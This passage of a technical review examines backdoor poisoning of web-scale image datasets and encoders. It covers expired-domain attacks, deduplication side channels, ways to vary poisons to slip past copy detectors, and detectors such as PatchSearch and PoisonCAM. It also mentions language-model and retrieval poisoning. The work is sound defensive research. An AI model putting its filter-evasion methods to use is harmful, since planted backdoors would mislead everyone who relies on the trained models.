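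ROVI is a dataset for image generators, so it is weak evidence of how builders prepare data for self-supervised encoders. But it shows that a dataset can be called "deduplicated" after a process that leaves nearly all of the poisons discussed here in place.

### Links whose content changes after the check

Peng and colleagues release their dataset as a list of image URLs with annotations. Many large datasets take this form, partly because of storage costs and copyright. Each user then downloads the images, possibly years after the builder checked them for duplicates.

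Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, show how an attacker can exploit this delay. Website owners rent their domain names and sometimes stop paying. The attacker searches the published list for an expired domain, buys it, and sets up a server that returns a poison at each listed address on that domain. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the poisons. Carlini and colleagues estimate that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, would have cost no more than $60 a year.

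In their own experiments, the researchers attacked models trained on images with captions. The attacker can't change the captions, so they looked for domains whose captions suited the attack. With 1,000 poisoned images in LAION-400M, they made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. An attack on a self-supervised encoder would be less restricted, because the training ignores captions and the attacker could use any image address. The attacker also wouldn't need varied poisons, because the same three cut-outs could recur thousands of times if nobody compares the images after the download.

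The cost of the attack again depends on whether it needs a fixed number of poisons or a fixed share of the dataset. An attacker who needs 650 images could probably get them from a single domain. Poisoning 0.5% of LAION-400M would take about 2 million images. Only 0.71% of the collection was on expired domains, so the attacker would have to acquire about 70% of those images.

To find out whether people still download these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset they studied, logged the requests, and returned an error message instead of images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of a real attack in CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million images, and in LAION-400M, and found none. But about 183 million LAION-400M images, 45% of the collection, had changed by August 2022, less than a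 year after its release. For those images, a comparison made at release does not cover the files that users now receive.

A dataset's builder can close this gap by publishing a cryptographic hash (SHA-256) of each file with its address, so that the downloading program can discard any file whose hash differs. After Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers, six datasets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION collections) began to publish hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most widely used download program, an option to check them. This protects only users who turn the option on, and three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no hashes.

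The check also discards clean images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the 2018 files. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which had presumably changed for harmless reasons such as recompression or resizing. Comparing perceptual hashes instead would keep most of these images, and COYO-700M publishes a perceptual hash for each of its images. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

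A matching fingerprint also shows only that a file hasn't changed since the builder fingerprinted it, so a poison that was already online when the builder collected the images will match. Developers can instead run the copy detector again on the files they downloaded, which restores whatever protection deduplication gives. DINOv2 avoids the problem for its web images because Oquab and colleagues compared the files they had downloaded themselves.

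### Using the filter to find out what a dataset contains

Whether deduplication keeps an image depends on which other images are in the dataset, and an outsider can exploit this. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) use this dependence in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* to find out whether a particular photograph was in a training set.

If the filter deletes every image that has a duplicate, an outsider can use it to test whether a particular photograph is in the training data. The outsider adds a copy with a wrong label, for example a picture of a cat labeled "truck". If the trained model hasn't learned the wrong label, the filter probably deleted the copy because the original was there too.

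The attack is weaker when the filter keeps one image from each group, because the original is then deleted only about half the time. Adding more identical copies doesn't help, since the filter reduces them to one. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore make several near-copies that each match the original but don't match each other.

If the threshold is α, the attack is designed to produce copies whose descriptors have similarity α to the original's and differ from it in mutually perpendicular directions. Any two copies then have similarity α². At a threshold of 0.9, that is 0.81, so the copies are linked only through the original. If the original is absent, the filter keeps all the copies. If it is present, it joins them into one component and the filter keeps a single image.

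The researchers tested this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They removed duplicates with a popular open-source tool at its default threshold of 0.9, and chose 250 photographs as targets. The table gives the share of targets in the training set that each attack identified while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the targets outside it.

| Deduplication rule | Copies added per target | Targets identified |
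|---|---|---|
| None (earlier poisoning attack) | 8 | 30.5% |
| Delete all copies | 1 | 99.6% |
| Keep one of each set of exact copies | 1 | 45.6% |
| Keep one of each set of near-copies | 8 | 96.0% |

The outsider can use a rough guess at the threshold, because the attack works if the real threshold lies between the guess and its square. Copies with a similarity of 0.76 to the original have a similarity of 0.58 to each other, so one set of copies could work at both DINOv2's first threshold and MONET's. The outsider would need the network that computes the descriptors, because Debenedetti and colleagues produce each copy by adjusting its pixels until its descriptor has the desired value.

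Their classifiers learned from labels, which a self-supervised encoder does not use. An outsider probing DINOv2 would need another sign that the encoder had learned the copies, and relying on it would probably make the test less reliable.

### Making the filter delete a clean image

The same dependence lets an outsider remove a photograph from the dataset. If the filter deletes every image in a group of duplicates, one edited copy is enough. If it keeps one at random, eight edited copies remove the original eight times out of nine, but one of them takes its place, so the dataset loses little unless that copy carries a trigger. Under MONET's rule, a single enlarged copy replaces the original every time.

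DINOv2's second pass may allow a more thorough deletion, because it removes every web image in a component that contains a benchmark photograph. An outsider could post a collage made mostly of a public benchmark photograph, with the target picture filling a fifth of the frame. In the pooling model from earlier sections, with equally strong features, the collage has a similarity of 0.85 to the benchmark photograph and 0.53 to the target. The first pass would not link the collage to the target, so both would remain. The second pass has a lower threshold, so the collage would connect the target to the benchmark photograph, and the program would delete the collage and the target.

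This calculation uses a hypothetical model, and nobody has reported trying the method. SSCD is weak at detecting small copied regions, so the collage's similarity to the target could fall below 0.45. The first pass could also remove the collage if the crawl contains another copy of the benchmark photograph. Even if the method works, it needs at least one collage per target, and losing one photograph makes no difference to an encoder trained on 142 million images. The method would be more useful to someone who wants to erase a rare category with only a few dozen pictures in the crawl.

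Deleting whole components would also remove more poisons. Where each poison matches one clean original, it would leave no poisons, while keeping one image at random from each pair would leave about half. But deleting whole components would also remove all of those clean originals, and anyone could remove any picture by posting one edited copy of it.

Filters built to catch poisons have a similar weakness. Debenedetti and colleagues tested FoolsGold, a defense for models that many devices train together by sending in updates. FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that resemble each other, since cooperating attackers tend to send similar ones. The researchers added a device with 50 photographs of one person and checked whether the shared model improved on them. If it didn't, they guessed that another device with pictures of that person was probably taking part. They were right 85% of the time,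 compared with 67.5% for a strong attacker who did not exploit the defense.

Deduplication can also undermine differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single example has much influence on the model. The guarantee assumes that adding one image changes the training set by one image, but with deduplication, adding one image can change whether many others are kept. Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to deduplicate, because skipping it would expose more.

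## How attackers could vary poisons, and what the variation costs them

An attacker who expects deduplication has reason to vary the poisons, because the filter deletes fewer of them when fewer pairs match. But a backdoor forms only if the poisons have something in common. The threat is serious to the extent that an attacker can change the features SSCD compares without changing those the encoder learns the backdoor from.

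### Where the two networks disagree

A good encoder places photographs of different Rottweilers close together, while SSCD keeps them apart. In principle, then, the encoder could represent 650 such photographs similarly while the filter finds no duplicates among them.

This argument holds for the content of the pictures, although SSCD differs from ordinary encoders only in degree. SSCD's training is based on SimCLR, which also produces ordinary encoders, and SimCLR's loss pushes two different Rottweilers apart in those encoders too. The breed still forms a group, presumably because the dogs share so many features, and SSCD needs its entropy term to counteract this grouping.

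The argument is weaker for the trigger. If an attacker varies the trigger using edits covered by the encoder's training, such as color shifts, SSCD has also learned to ignore those changes, so it still rates the poisons as equally similar. If the attacker varies the trigger in some other way, the encoder may learn the variants as separate patterns.

Poisons that share a copied piece of an image may be about as easy to find with an ordinary self-supervised encoder as with a copy descriptor, which would further limit how attackers can vary them. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) attacked image generators with poisons that each contain a piece of one copyrighted picture. For 400 pictures from a collection of Pokémon images, they sorted the poisoned dataset by similarity to the copyrighted picture and recorded the rank of the closest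 poison. On average it ranked 18th with SSCD, the copy descriptor, 19th with DINO, the self-supervised encoder, and 74th with CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions. This is weak evidence because the collection holds only about 840 cartoons in one style, but it fits the idea that the first two kinds of network give different similarity ratings to different pictures of the same kind of thing and much closer ratings to copied pixels.

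### Different base images

An attacker can use a new photograph for every poison so that the pictures as a whole don't resemble each other. The attack on the Rottweiler category already does this. The encoder can still learn the association because every poison shows a Rottweiler with the same square.

A poison set made of many different photographs can be less effective than one that reuses a few objects. Zhang and colleagues gave the older attacks 650 photographs from the classification task's own dataset, which they regard as an advantage. Across four tasks, the pasted square succeeded on 1% to 14% of test images, and CTRL, which adds a faint pattern to the color channels, succeeded on 18% to 35%. Both did much worse than CorruptEncoder on the same tasks.

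Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to the layout: both crops of a patched photograph come from the same picture of the target category, so the encoder does not build a strong link between the trigger and that category. Variety is unlikely to be the cause, since Noisy Alignment used about as many reference photographs as poisons and still succeeded on most test images. A varied set can therefore work well, but the attacker needs several hundred photographs of the target category that look different from one another and that nobody else has posted.

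Attackers give up much less by varying the background. In an attack that pastes a cut-out object into a scene, any scene works. The variation even helps the backdoor, because it keeps the encoder from tying the trigger to one particular scene. An attacker who only wants a strong backdoor would therefore vary backgrounds even without trying to evade deduplication.

Varying the trigger's position would make the attack somewhat less successful and barely help it evade the filter. Zhang and colleagues placed the trigger at random within a central area to make it less conspicuous, but in their tests the attack succeeded more often when the trigger sat exactly at the position they had calculated. The variation would do little against the filter because SSCD's pooling mostly discards position.

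### More reference objects, or more views of one

Deduplication looks strongest as a defense when the attacker has only three cut-outs. With the widest of the three invented spreads of similarity, the random-graph estimate is that about 8 of 650 such poisons would survive. At the same match rate, about 200 would survive with ten cut-outs and about 560 with fifty.

These figures depend on all the model's assumptions, including that poisons with different objects never match. Even under other assumptions, though, the filter would probably do best only when the attacker's collection is tiny.

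This variation also keeps the backdoor effective, at least at first. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher success with more reference images to the greater chance that the downstream classifier recognizes some of them. With fifty objects, each would appear with the trigger only 13 times instead of 217, so the encoder would have to connect the trigger with the category as a whole. An encoder that groups Rottweilers well might do that easily, but using more objects could weaken the connection.

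The attacker needs a photograph and a traced outline of each object, which takes labor, though fifty is still less than a tenth of what the Rottweiler attack needs.

An attacker would give up even less by using several views of one animal. Under the definition behind SSCD, photographs of the same dog from the front and from the side are different source images. In the pooling model, the similarity of two poisons is the object's share of the descriptor multiplied by the similarity of the two views. If the object makes up half of the descriptor and the views have a similarity of 0.5, the poisons have a similarity of 0.25. Even if the object makes up 80%, the views would need a similarity of 0.75 for the poisons to reach 0.6. Consecutive frames of a video might be that similar, but photographs from different sides probably are not.

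New views of the same animal help the attacker less than new animals do, though. If a classifier mistakes one unusual Rottweiler for a Doberman, it may do so from most angles, and all the poisons made from that dog would then train the wrong association. Nobody appears to have compared the two options on a self-supervised encoder.

### Triggers that change form

Using a different trigger in each poison would remove the only pixels that the Rottweiler poisons share. An attacker would gain little from this against SSCD, because two poisons with the same trigger most likely do not match anyway unless their backgrounds are plain.

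Varying the trigger could remove nearly all of the attack's effect, because the recurring trigger is half of the signal. Suppose an attacker divides 650 poisons equally among five unrelated patterns and the encoder learns each one separately. If the effect falls with the square of the number of poisons, as it roughly did with MoCo v2, the 130 poisons for each pattern would cause about 18 additional errors, compared with about 440 for 650 poisons that share one pattern.

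Zhang and colleagues report that a colorful trigger worked better than a plain white or purple one, which they explain by its being rarer in the training data. An attacker using many patterns would therefore need each of them to be distinctive. Zhang and colleagues also attacked three target categories at once with a separate trigger for each, and all three attacks succeeded, so one encoder can evidently learn several triggers. Learning several forms of a trigger for one category is different, because the attacker would have to divide the poisoned images among them.

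Published attacks on self-supervised encoders seem to avoid the problem by keeping the trigger fixed. *DEFUSE* (2026), a defense paper, lists four kinds of poisoning: triggers in images with altered captions, patched photographs of the target category, patterns in the frequency domain, and carefully placed triggers. Each uses one trigger per target. Making a trigger invisible is different from varying it. *FIDA* (2026), which concerns encoders for faces, describes an earlier attack whose imperceptible trigger is designed to survive the image edits usually applied during training. Such a trigger is hard to see but, like CTRL's, leaves each poison easy to match to its base image. Some attacks on models that learn from labels use a different trigger in every image, but there the shared label can link the different forms.

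The closest evidence that a model can learn a mark whose appearance changes comes from image generators. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) inserted one logo into many training images, adapted it to the style of each, and then fine-tuned SDXL, an openly available generator, on them. The logo appeared in 45% of new pictures when all the training images carried it and in 10.5% when a quarter did, though no prompt mentioned it. These rates are averages over eight invented logos, for training images made with the generator Midjourney.

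So restyling does not destroy the signal. But 25% is fifty times the share of poisons in the Rottweiler experiment. When the logo was tied to the word "backpack" as a text trigger, poisoning only 5% of the data put the logo in 48.5% of the pictures. A self-supervised encoder has no captions to link to the logo, though photographs of a single category might serve a similar purpose.

Jang and colleagues compare each altered image with its original using CLIP similarity, on which identical images score 1. The average was 0.970 for their blended logos and 0.935 for logos simply pasted on. They do not give copy-detection scores among their main results. Careful blending thus hides the logo from a person but also makes the poison a closer copy of the clean picture, so the attacker would have to keep the originals offline. They also concede that a filter could examine many images together, since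 GPT-4o noticed the repeated logo when they showed it several images at once.

### Generated images

Most of the extra work so far is in collecting images, either hundreds of photographs of one category or dozens of animals to cut out. An image generator could supply both. Its pictures have no clean original on the web, and it can draw a new dog for every poison, so generated images have the greatest potential of these variations to weaken deduplication. It is an open question whether an encoder learns the same thing from a generated Rottweiler as from a photograph, since the attacks on self-supervised encoders described in the earlier sections use real photographs.

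*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up stored documents before it answers. The researchers added five image-text pairs to a large collection for each targeted question. In one version of the attack, all five images were copies of the picture in the question. In the other, a generator drew the images, and the researchers altered their pixels slightly so that the lookup system would rank them near the question. They tested a defense that deletes images with identical SHA-256 hashes. The table gives the share of questions that received the attacker's answer.

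| Images in the poisons | InfoSeek, before | InfoSeek, after | OVEN, before | OVEN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated and altered | 94% | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| Identical copies | 98% | 54% | 96% | 78% |

Deduplication removed none of the generated images because no two files were identical, and any change to a file changes its hash. This result is therefore weak evidence about SSCD, which Liu, Yuan and colleagues did not test. In the second row, deduplication reduced five poisons to one. That poison could fill only one of the three places in the search results, but it still decided more than half of the answers. A backdoor in an encoder needs far more than one surviving poison, so deletion should weaken it more.

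The experiment is also a small example of the central argument, since the generated images differ as files but the lookup network that the attack targets places them all close to the same question. Making them required access to that network's internal parameters. A defense that uses a generator to clean every image cut their success on OVEN from 88% to about 22%, but cut that of identical copies by only 4 percentage points. The cleaning took 23 hours on four high-end processors for 335,135 images and lowered accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%. Small changes crafted for the purpose can fool learned image matchers in general, so a copy descriptor's performance on ordinary edits is weak evidence of how it would perform against someone trying to mislead it.

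Two studies of text-to-image models do report SSCD scores. SilentBadDiffusion, by Wang and colleagues, is an attack meant to make a generator reproduce a copyrighted picture that never appears whole in the training data. Each poison shows one piece of the picture in a newly generated scene. For each target picture, Wang and colleagues took the highest SSCD score between it and any of its poisons. These scores averaged 0.443 for the Pokémon images and 0.434 for the Midjourney images, below the 0.5 that they treat as a sign of copying. In the Pokémon collection, the closest clean image scored higher, at 0.486.

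Those figures compare poisons only with the target, but deduplication depends on how similar the poisons are to each other. The scores are also low partly because Wang and colleagues screened their poisons with SSCD and regenerated any that came too close to the target. About 24 poisons share each piece, and in the pooling model, poisons with the same score against the target can have very different scores against each other. If a piece makes up 30% of the target's descriptor and 60% of each poison's, a poison scores 0.42 against the target and two poisons score 0.60 against each other. If it makes up 60% of the target's descriptor and 30% of each poison's, the score against the target is still 0.42, but two poisons score only 0.30 against each other.

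If the filter did merge each group, about five poisons would remain, because the Midjourney pictures had about five pieces on average. Wang and colleagues tested a similar case by training on only 6 of their 118 poisons among 10,000 clean images. None of the model's pictures then counted as a copy, compared with 15.7% with all 118 poisons.

The same experiments show that this attack's success depends on the poisons' share of the dataset. With 118 poisons, the rate of copies fell from 25.2% among 5,000 clean images to 1.1% among 60,000. The rates were similar when the shares were nearly equal, at 4.6% for 118 poisons among 30,000 clean images and 3.7% for 36 among 10,000. If self-supervised encoders behave like this, an attacker would need more varied poisons as the dataset grew, and a generator would matter even more. But fine-tuning an existing model on thousands of images is very different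 from training an encoder on 142 million.

An attacker may get by with fewer poisons by putting more of the signal into each one. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, extended SilentBadDiffusion by placing two pieces of the target in every poison, or three pieces with reduced visual detail. They trained on 500 clean images, far fewer than before, and measured how often the model copied the target.

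| Poisons | One piece each | Two pieces each | Three pieces with less detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 38.3% | 67.8% | 60.7% |
| 59 | 15.4% | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 36 | 13.9% | 54.4% | 45.4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.2% | 12.7% |

Two pieces worked better with 59 poisons than with 118, which suggests that the results depend a good deal on chance. Still, the denser poisons did better at every dose, and the densest had some effect with only six. The highest similarity to the target averaged 0.408 with two pieces and 0.469 with three, compared with 0.434 for the original attack. Yang and colleagues had expected more pieces to raise the similarity, but only three pieces did.

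They do not report how similar the poisons are to each other, but denser poisons should be more alike and so easier to filter out. If a picture has five pieces and each poison contains one at random, two poisons share a piece 20% of the time. With two pieces each, they share at least one 70% of the time, and with three each, they always do. Putting more pieces in each poison would let the attack work with fewer poisons, but it would also give the filter many more pairs to match.

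## Testing and strengthening the filter

All the similarities between poisons given so far are estimates, because no published study appears to have run poisons aimed at self-supervised encoders through a copy detector. In the nearest experiment, Liu, Yuan and colleagues deleted only identical files, and they deleted them from a collection that a model searches before answering, not from an encoder's training data. The researchers who built detectors for the Rottweiler attack worked with training sets that still contained every poison.

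MONET offers indirect evidence about small overlays. After Aubin and colleagues merged all pairs with an SSCD similarity of at least 0.75, two watermark detectors still flagged 3.36 million images, about 3% of what remained. Websites often put the same mark on all their pictures. If a shared mark were enough to raise similarity to 0.75, merging would have left roughly one picture per site, and millions of marked images could hardly have remained. So a shared trigger square probably doesn't link two photographs at that threshold either. The evidence is weaker for DINOv2's lower thresholds, and watermarks are usually fainter than the published triggers.

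### A test with published poisons

A dataset team could replace the estimates with measurements, and most of the work needs little computing. The test should include the patched photographs of Saha and colleagues, CorruptEncoder's cut-outs, Noisy Alignment's joined photographs and CTRL's color ripples, because the images in each set have different features in common. The code for the patched photographs is public and covers ten target categories. Each poison in that set replaces its base image, so the set contains no clean copies. The team should run the filter once on the set as published and once with the clean photographs added back.

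The team also needs a large pool of clean web images. Aubin and colleagues released SSCD descriptors for all 103.8 million MONET images and a search index, so the team would only need to compute descriptors for a few thousand poisons. MONET's builders already removed most pairs with similarity above 0.75, but the pool can still show how many more clean images would match at thresholds of 0.6 or 0.45. Since DINOv2's pipeline may use a different version of SSCD from MONET's, the team should repeat the measurements with an SSCD model trained on ImageNet.

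The next step is to plot the similarities for these groups of pairs:

- two poisons from the same set
- the same two photographs before the attacker altered them
- a poison and its own base image
- two clean images, drawn once at random from the pool and once from the target category

Comparing the similarity of two poisons with that of their underlying photographs shows how much similarity the trigger or the object adds. The upper end of the similarity distribution matters more than the average. A set of 650 poisons has 210,925 pairs, and about 325 matches, if spread evenly, are enough to halve the number of survivors. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain only one or two matches, so the team should compute every pair and plot the counts on a logarithmic scale.

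The team then applies the thresholds 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75 and counts components and survivors, first among the poisons alone and then with the clean pool included. Running the search twice, once exactly and once with the pipeline's compressed vectors and 64-neighbor limit, would show how many matches the pipeline misses. If the program picks representatives at random, the expected number of survivors is more informative than the count from a single run.

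### Retraining on what is left

To find out whether the backdoor still works after deduplication, the team has to train encoders on ImageNet-100 and count how many patched test images the classifier assigns to the target category. The number of poisoned images left after filtering doesn't measure this.

| Training set | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No poisons | Errors that occur without a backdoor |
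| All 650 poisons | The attack at full strength |
| Only the poisons that the filter keeps | The attack after deduplication |
| The same number of poisons, drawn at random | Whether the filter does more than lower the dose |
| No poisons, after filtering | The filter's cost in accuracy |

The attack must work well against the training method, or any effect of the filter will be hard to see. MoCo v3 with a vision transformer is a better choice than MoCo v2 because Tejankar and colleagues found the attack more than twice as strong against MoCo v3.

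For one attack, ten target categories and three thresholds, the plan requires 74 encoders. The team could roughly halve the compute by stopping training early. In *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, the laptop backdoor had reached 86% of its final number of false positives after 100 of 200 passes over the data, and the goose backdoor had reached 70%.

If nearly every poison survives at 0.6, the team can skip the retraining, which would only reproduce the published attack. If the poisons match their clean base images but not each other, the filter helps only when the crawl contains those base images, so the two runs with and without them will differ sharply.

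Suppose instead that the filter keeps 106 poisons and the backdoor nearly disappears. If 106 randomly chosen poisons have an equally weak effect, the filter worked simply by reducing the number of poisons. If the surviving poisons produce a stronger backdoor than the random ones, the survivor count understates the danger. This could happen because the filter keeps the poisons that least resemble the others, and a varied set may teach the association better. A weaker backdoor would suggest that the filter tends to delete the most effective poisons, for example those with plain backgrounds, where the trigger stands out.

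If the filter deletes half of the poisons and the attack hardly weakens, the dataset contained more poisons than the attack needed. Repeating the experiment with 300 and 150 poisons would show where the attack starts to fail. Attack success could rise at 0.45 if the filter deletes clean photographs of the target category, because a larger share of that category would then carry the trigger.

The unpoisoned set would probably understate the loss of clean images, because ImageNet is hand-assembled and has fewer near-duplicates than a web crawl, so the team should count the clean images lost from the web pool too. It could also hold the number of poisons at 650 and add clean web images until the collection is ten times as large. That would be the first direct evidence on whether these attacks need a fixed number of poisons or a fixed share of the dataset.

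### A looser threshold

The simplest way to strengthen the filter is to lower its threshold, which should work best against reused objects. In the case where 620 of CorruptEncoder's 650 poisons survive at a threshold of 0.6, similarities are spread narrowly around 0.40. At 0.5, about 4.8% of the pairs that share an object would match. Each poison would match about ten others, and only three poisons would survive, one per object. The lower threshold would barely affect the patched Rottweilers, because most of their similarities are below 0.4 under the pooling model.

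The loss of clean images is known only for the published pipelines. MONET lost 4.5% of its pool at a threshold of 0.75, and DINOv2 lost about 15% at 0.6. Nobody appears to have published the effect of a threshold of 0.5 on a whole web pool.

The loss of clean images could rise suddenly as the threshold drops, because clean images form chains too. In the random-graph model, an average of 1.5 matches per image puts 58% of all images into one component, and the program keeps only one image from it. Real matches are clustered, so a loss that large is unlikely at a threshold of 0.6. Still, a team shouldn't assume that each small reduction in the threshold removes about as many clean images as the last.

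The team can avoid chains by deleting an image only if it matches one already kept. That protects clean images, but it also protects poisons. In the example above, a standard estimate for random graphs gives about 51 surviving poisons per object, or about 150 in all, instead of 3. Alternatively, the team can delete at 0.6 as before and use 0.5 only to flag groups for closer inspection, without automatically losing any clean images.

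### Matching regions as well as whole images

A whole-image descriptor dilutes whatever two poisons share, so a filter that compares regions should link poisons that SSCD misses. A second stage that checks local details of SSCD's matches would not find these poisons, because it can only reject pairs. The filter would have to search by region from the start, or pass many low-scoring pairs to the second stage.

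*PoisonedParrot* (2025), a paper on poisoning language models, proposes a defense for text, ParrotTrap, that could be adapted to images. ParrotTrap splits each training text into overlapping sequences of a few words. It gives the text a score *x* if at least *x* of its sequences each appear in at least *x* other texts, and treats texts with high scores as poisons. Ordinary texts should score low because few of their sequences recur widely.

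An image version might cut a 224-pixel picture into 49 tiles, each 32 pixels wide, and count the tiles that recur in other pictures. A reference object filling 35% of the picture covers about 17 tiles, so a CorruptEncoder poison could score up to 17. A 50-pixel square fully covers at most one tile, so a Rottweiler poison would score about 1, no more than a picture with a watermark. The tiles would also have to overlap, because an attacker can shift an object relative to the tile borders.

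This filter would delete clean images that share a logo, flag, template or watermark. MONET's detectors flagged 3.36 million watermarked images, about 3% of the pool, which gives a rough idea of the loss if the filter deleted pictures that share only a watermark. Aubin and colleagues removed those images anyway, but a builder who wants to keep them would have to exempt common marks, and an attacker could then use one as the trigger. The search would also be much larger, because at 49 descriptors per image, DINOv2's pool of 1.3 billion images would need 64 billion descriptors.

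### Inspecting components, or deleting all of them

A large component is a warning sign. Aubin and colleagues retrieved 64 neighbors per image partly because that covered the largest group of near-duplicates they saw after the hash filter. A component of 217 poisons that share one dog would be more than three times that size. Inspection should come after the hash filter, because the unfiltered crawl contains huge groups of flags and error icons.

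Inspecting components takes labor but requires no clean images. Whether a reviewer notices the poisons depends on how the attacker made them. Jang and colleagues showed people 25 images containing the same logo and 25 originals and asked which were suitable for training. Participants easily spotted pasted logos but rarely spotted ones blended into the scene. GPT-4o rejected the blended images about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. CorruptEncoder pastes its objects, so a reviewer should notice one dog cut-out on 200 backgrounds.

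Inspecting the largest component can also help find poisons outside it. Even if 187 poisons survive because they match nothing, the component may still contain 379 others. A reviewer who finds the trigger there can train a classifier to look for it in the rest of the collection. The PatchSearch detector, described below, needs only 20 examples to train its classifier.

Deleting every image in a component, instead of keeping one, mainly affects poisons paired with their clean originals. It would add little against CorruptEncoder wherever the usual keep-one rule already leaves only one poison per object.

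This would remove one more image from every component. In the worst case, when all components are pairs, the loss would double, to at most 9% for MONET's SSCD step and 31% for DINOv2's first pass. The additional images lost would be ones that someone reposted, and some would be popular or useful.

An option that discards fewer images is to keep the image in each component that is most similar, on average, to the others. If a component has one poison and two nearly identical clean copies, that image is a clean copy. This rule discards no more images than the usual one. An attacker can defeat MONET's preference for high resolution by enlarging the poison, but that doesn't work against this rule. The attacker could still get a poison kept by posting more poisoned copies than there are clean ones, and the rule produces a tie when a component has only two images.

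### Detectors that search for the trigger

These changes leave most of the patched photographs in the dataset unless a clean copy is also present. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for poisoned image-text pairs, notes that filtering training data for quality is different from filtering it for malicious influence. Backdoor detectors measure that influence directly.

PatchSearch, by Tejankar and colleagues, trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters by their vectors. For each image it tests, it finds the 60-pixel square that contributes most to the image's cluster assignment, pastes that square onto 1,000 other images, and counts how many move to the tested image's cluster. A trigger should move far more of them than an ordinary patch, such as one of dog fur.

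To save time, the program scores two images from each cluster, drops the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters, and repeats until no clusters are left. It scores about 8,000 images this way, or 6% of ImageNet-100. It then trains a classifier to recognize the 20 highest-scoring patches and deletes every training image in which the classifier finds one.

PoisonCAM, the detector in the paper on cluster activation masking, finds the suspicious square differently. It hides different regions of the image in 256 trials and records which ones make the image change cluster or move away from its cluster's center. The later steps are nearly the same.

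The table shows average results with MoCo v3 and a vision transformer on ImageNet-100. Recall is the share of poisons that a detector finds. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Detector | Poisons in the data | Images removed | Recall | Precision | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, by its developers | 0.5% | 1,567 | 98.8% | 48.3% | about 800 |
| PatchSearch, rerun for the PoisonCAM paper | 0.5% | 12,808 | 84.4% | 5.4% | about 12,100 |
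| PoisonCAM | 0.5% | 1,571 | 98.7% | 49.3% | about 800 |
| PatchSearch, by its developers | 1% | 2,368 | 99.0% | 59.5% | about 1,000 |
| PatchSearch, rerun for the PoisonCAM paper | 1% | 10,741 | 99.0% | 20.9% | about 8,500 |
| PoisonCAM | 1% | 2,215 | 99.1% | 64.3% | about 800 |

In the developers' tests, PatchSearch would leave about 8 of 650 poisons. After retraining, attack success fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 70.6% to 70.2%. In the rerun, PatchSearch reduced attack success from 38.8% to 4.8%, but the laptop backdoor still worked on 24.5% of images. PoisonCAM reduced attack success to 0.7%.

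The two sets of PatchSearch results come from nominally the same setting. The second team used the official code but had to train its own encoder, so either PatchSearch depends heavily on the encoder or something went wrong in the rerun. The second team also stood to benefit from a weak baseline. Until another team repeats the comparison, a user of PatchSearch should expect to lose anywhere from under 1% to about 10% of the clean images.

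A filter can also delete many clean images when a dataset contains no poison. On unpoisoned data, PatchSearch deleted about 6,000 images, or 5%, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.2%. This is probably because PatchSearch always gives its 20 highest-scoring patches to the classifier, even when none of them is a trigger. *SCR* (2026) describes a detector for labeled data that first checks whether any category looks suspicious. On three unpoisoned datasets, it found no suspicious categories and deleted nothing. Unlabeled datasets have no categories to check, but clusters might work instead.

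A builder who already deletes 15% of the images as duplicates would accept losing 1% or even 5%. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. PatchSearch requires training an encoder on the suspect data before cleaning it, although Tejankar and colleagues note that this encoder can use a different method and network from the final one. Scoring 6% of DINOv2's 142 million images, with 1,000 pasted copies each, would take 8.5 billion runs of the encoder, equivalent to 60 passes over the whole collection.

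The search also works only if the first encoder has learned the backdoor well. The attack on MoCo v2 was too weak for PatchSearch to detect, so the researchers cleaned that dataset with the stronger MoCo v3 encoder. Tejankar and colleagues also state that the trigger has to be a patch and smaller than the objects in the picture. CTRL's ripples don't meet the first condition.

Changing the training can weaken the backdoor without deleting images. Tejankar and colleagues tested i-CutMix, which pastes random pieces of other images into each training image. It lowered attack success from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised ordinary accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Pasting black boxes or noise instead hardly helped. They suggest that the foreign pieces force the encoder to rely on the whole image rather than one small patch. Combining PatchSearch with i-CutMix lowered attack success to 0.4%, about the same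 as for a clean encoder.

### Detectors built for other kinds of poison

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) proposes a Poisoned Data Detector that would screen images before training. An existing encoder turns each image into a vector, and a simple classifier labels the vector normal or poisoned. The best version perfectly separated normal from poisoned images in a test set after training on only 100 images.

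But the "poisons" in these experiments are adversarial examples, photographs with small changes across their pixels that make an already trained classifier fail. They contain no pasted triggers or reused objects, and the researchers did not train an encoder on them to test whether they plant a backdoor. Even among adversarial examples, the detector did worse on C&W, a method that makes the smallest possible changes. Its high accuracy is therefore no evidence that it would detect a Rottweiler photograph with a pasted trigger, which looks ordinary outside the patch.

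Huang, Erfani and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), target poisons in CLIP's training data. They found that a poisoned image tends to lie in a sparse neighborhood of the trained model's vectors, because there are few poisons in the data. One of their detectors scores an image *q* by

score(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*q*) / dist(*o*)

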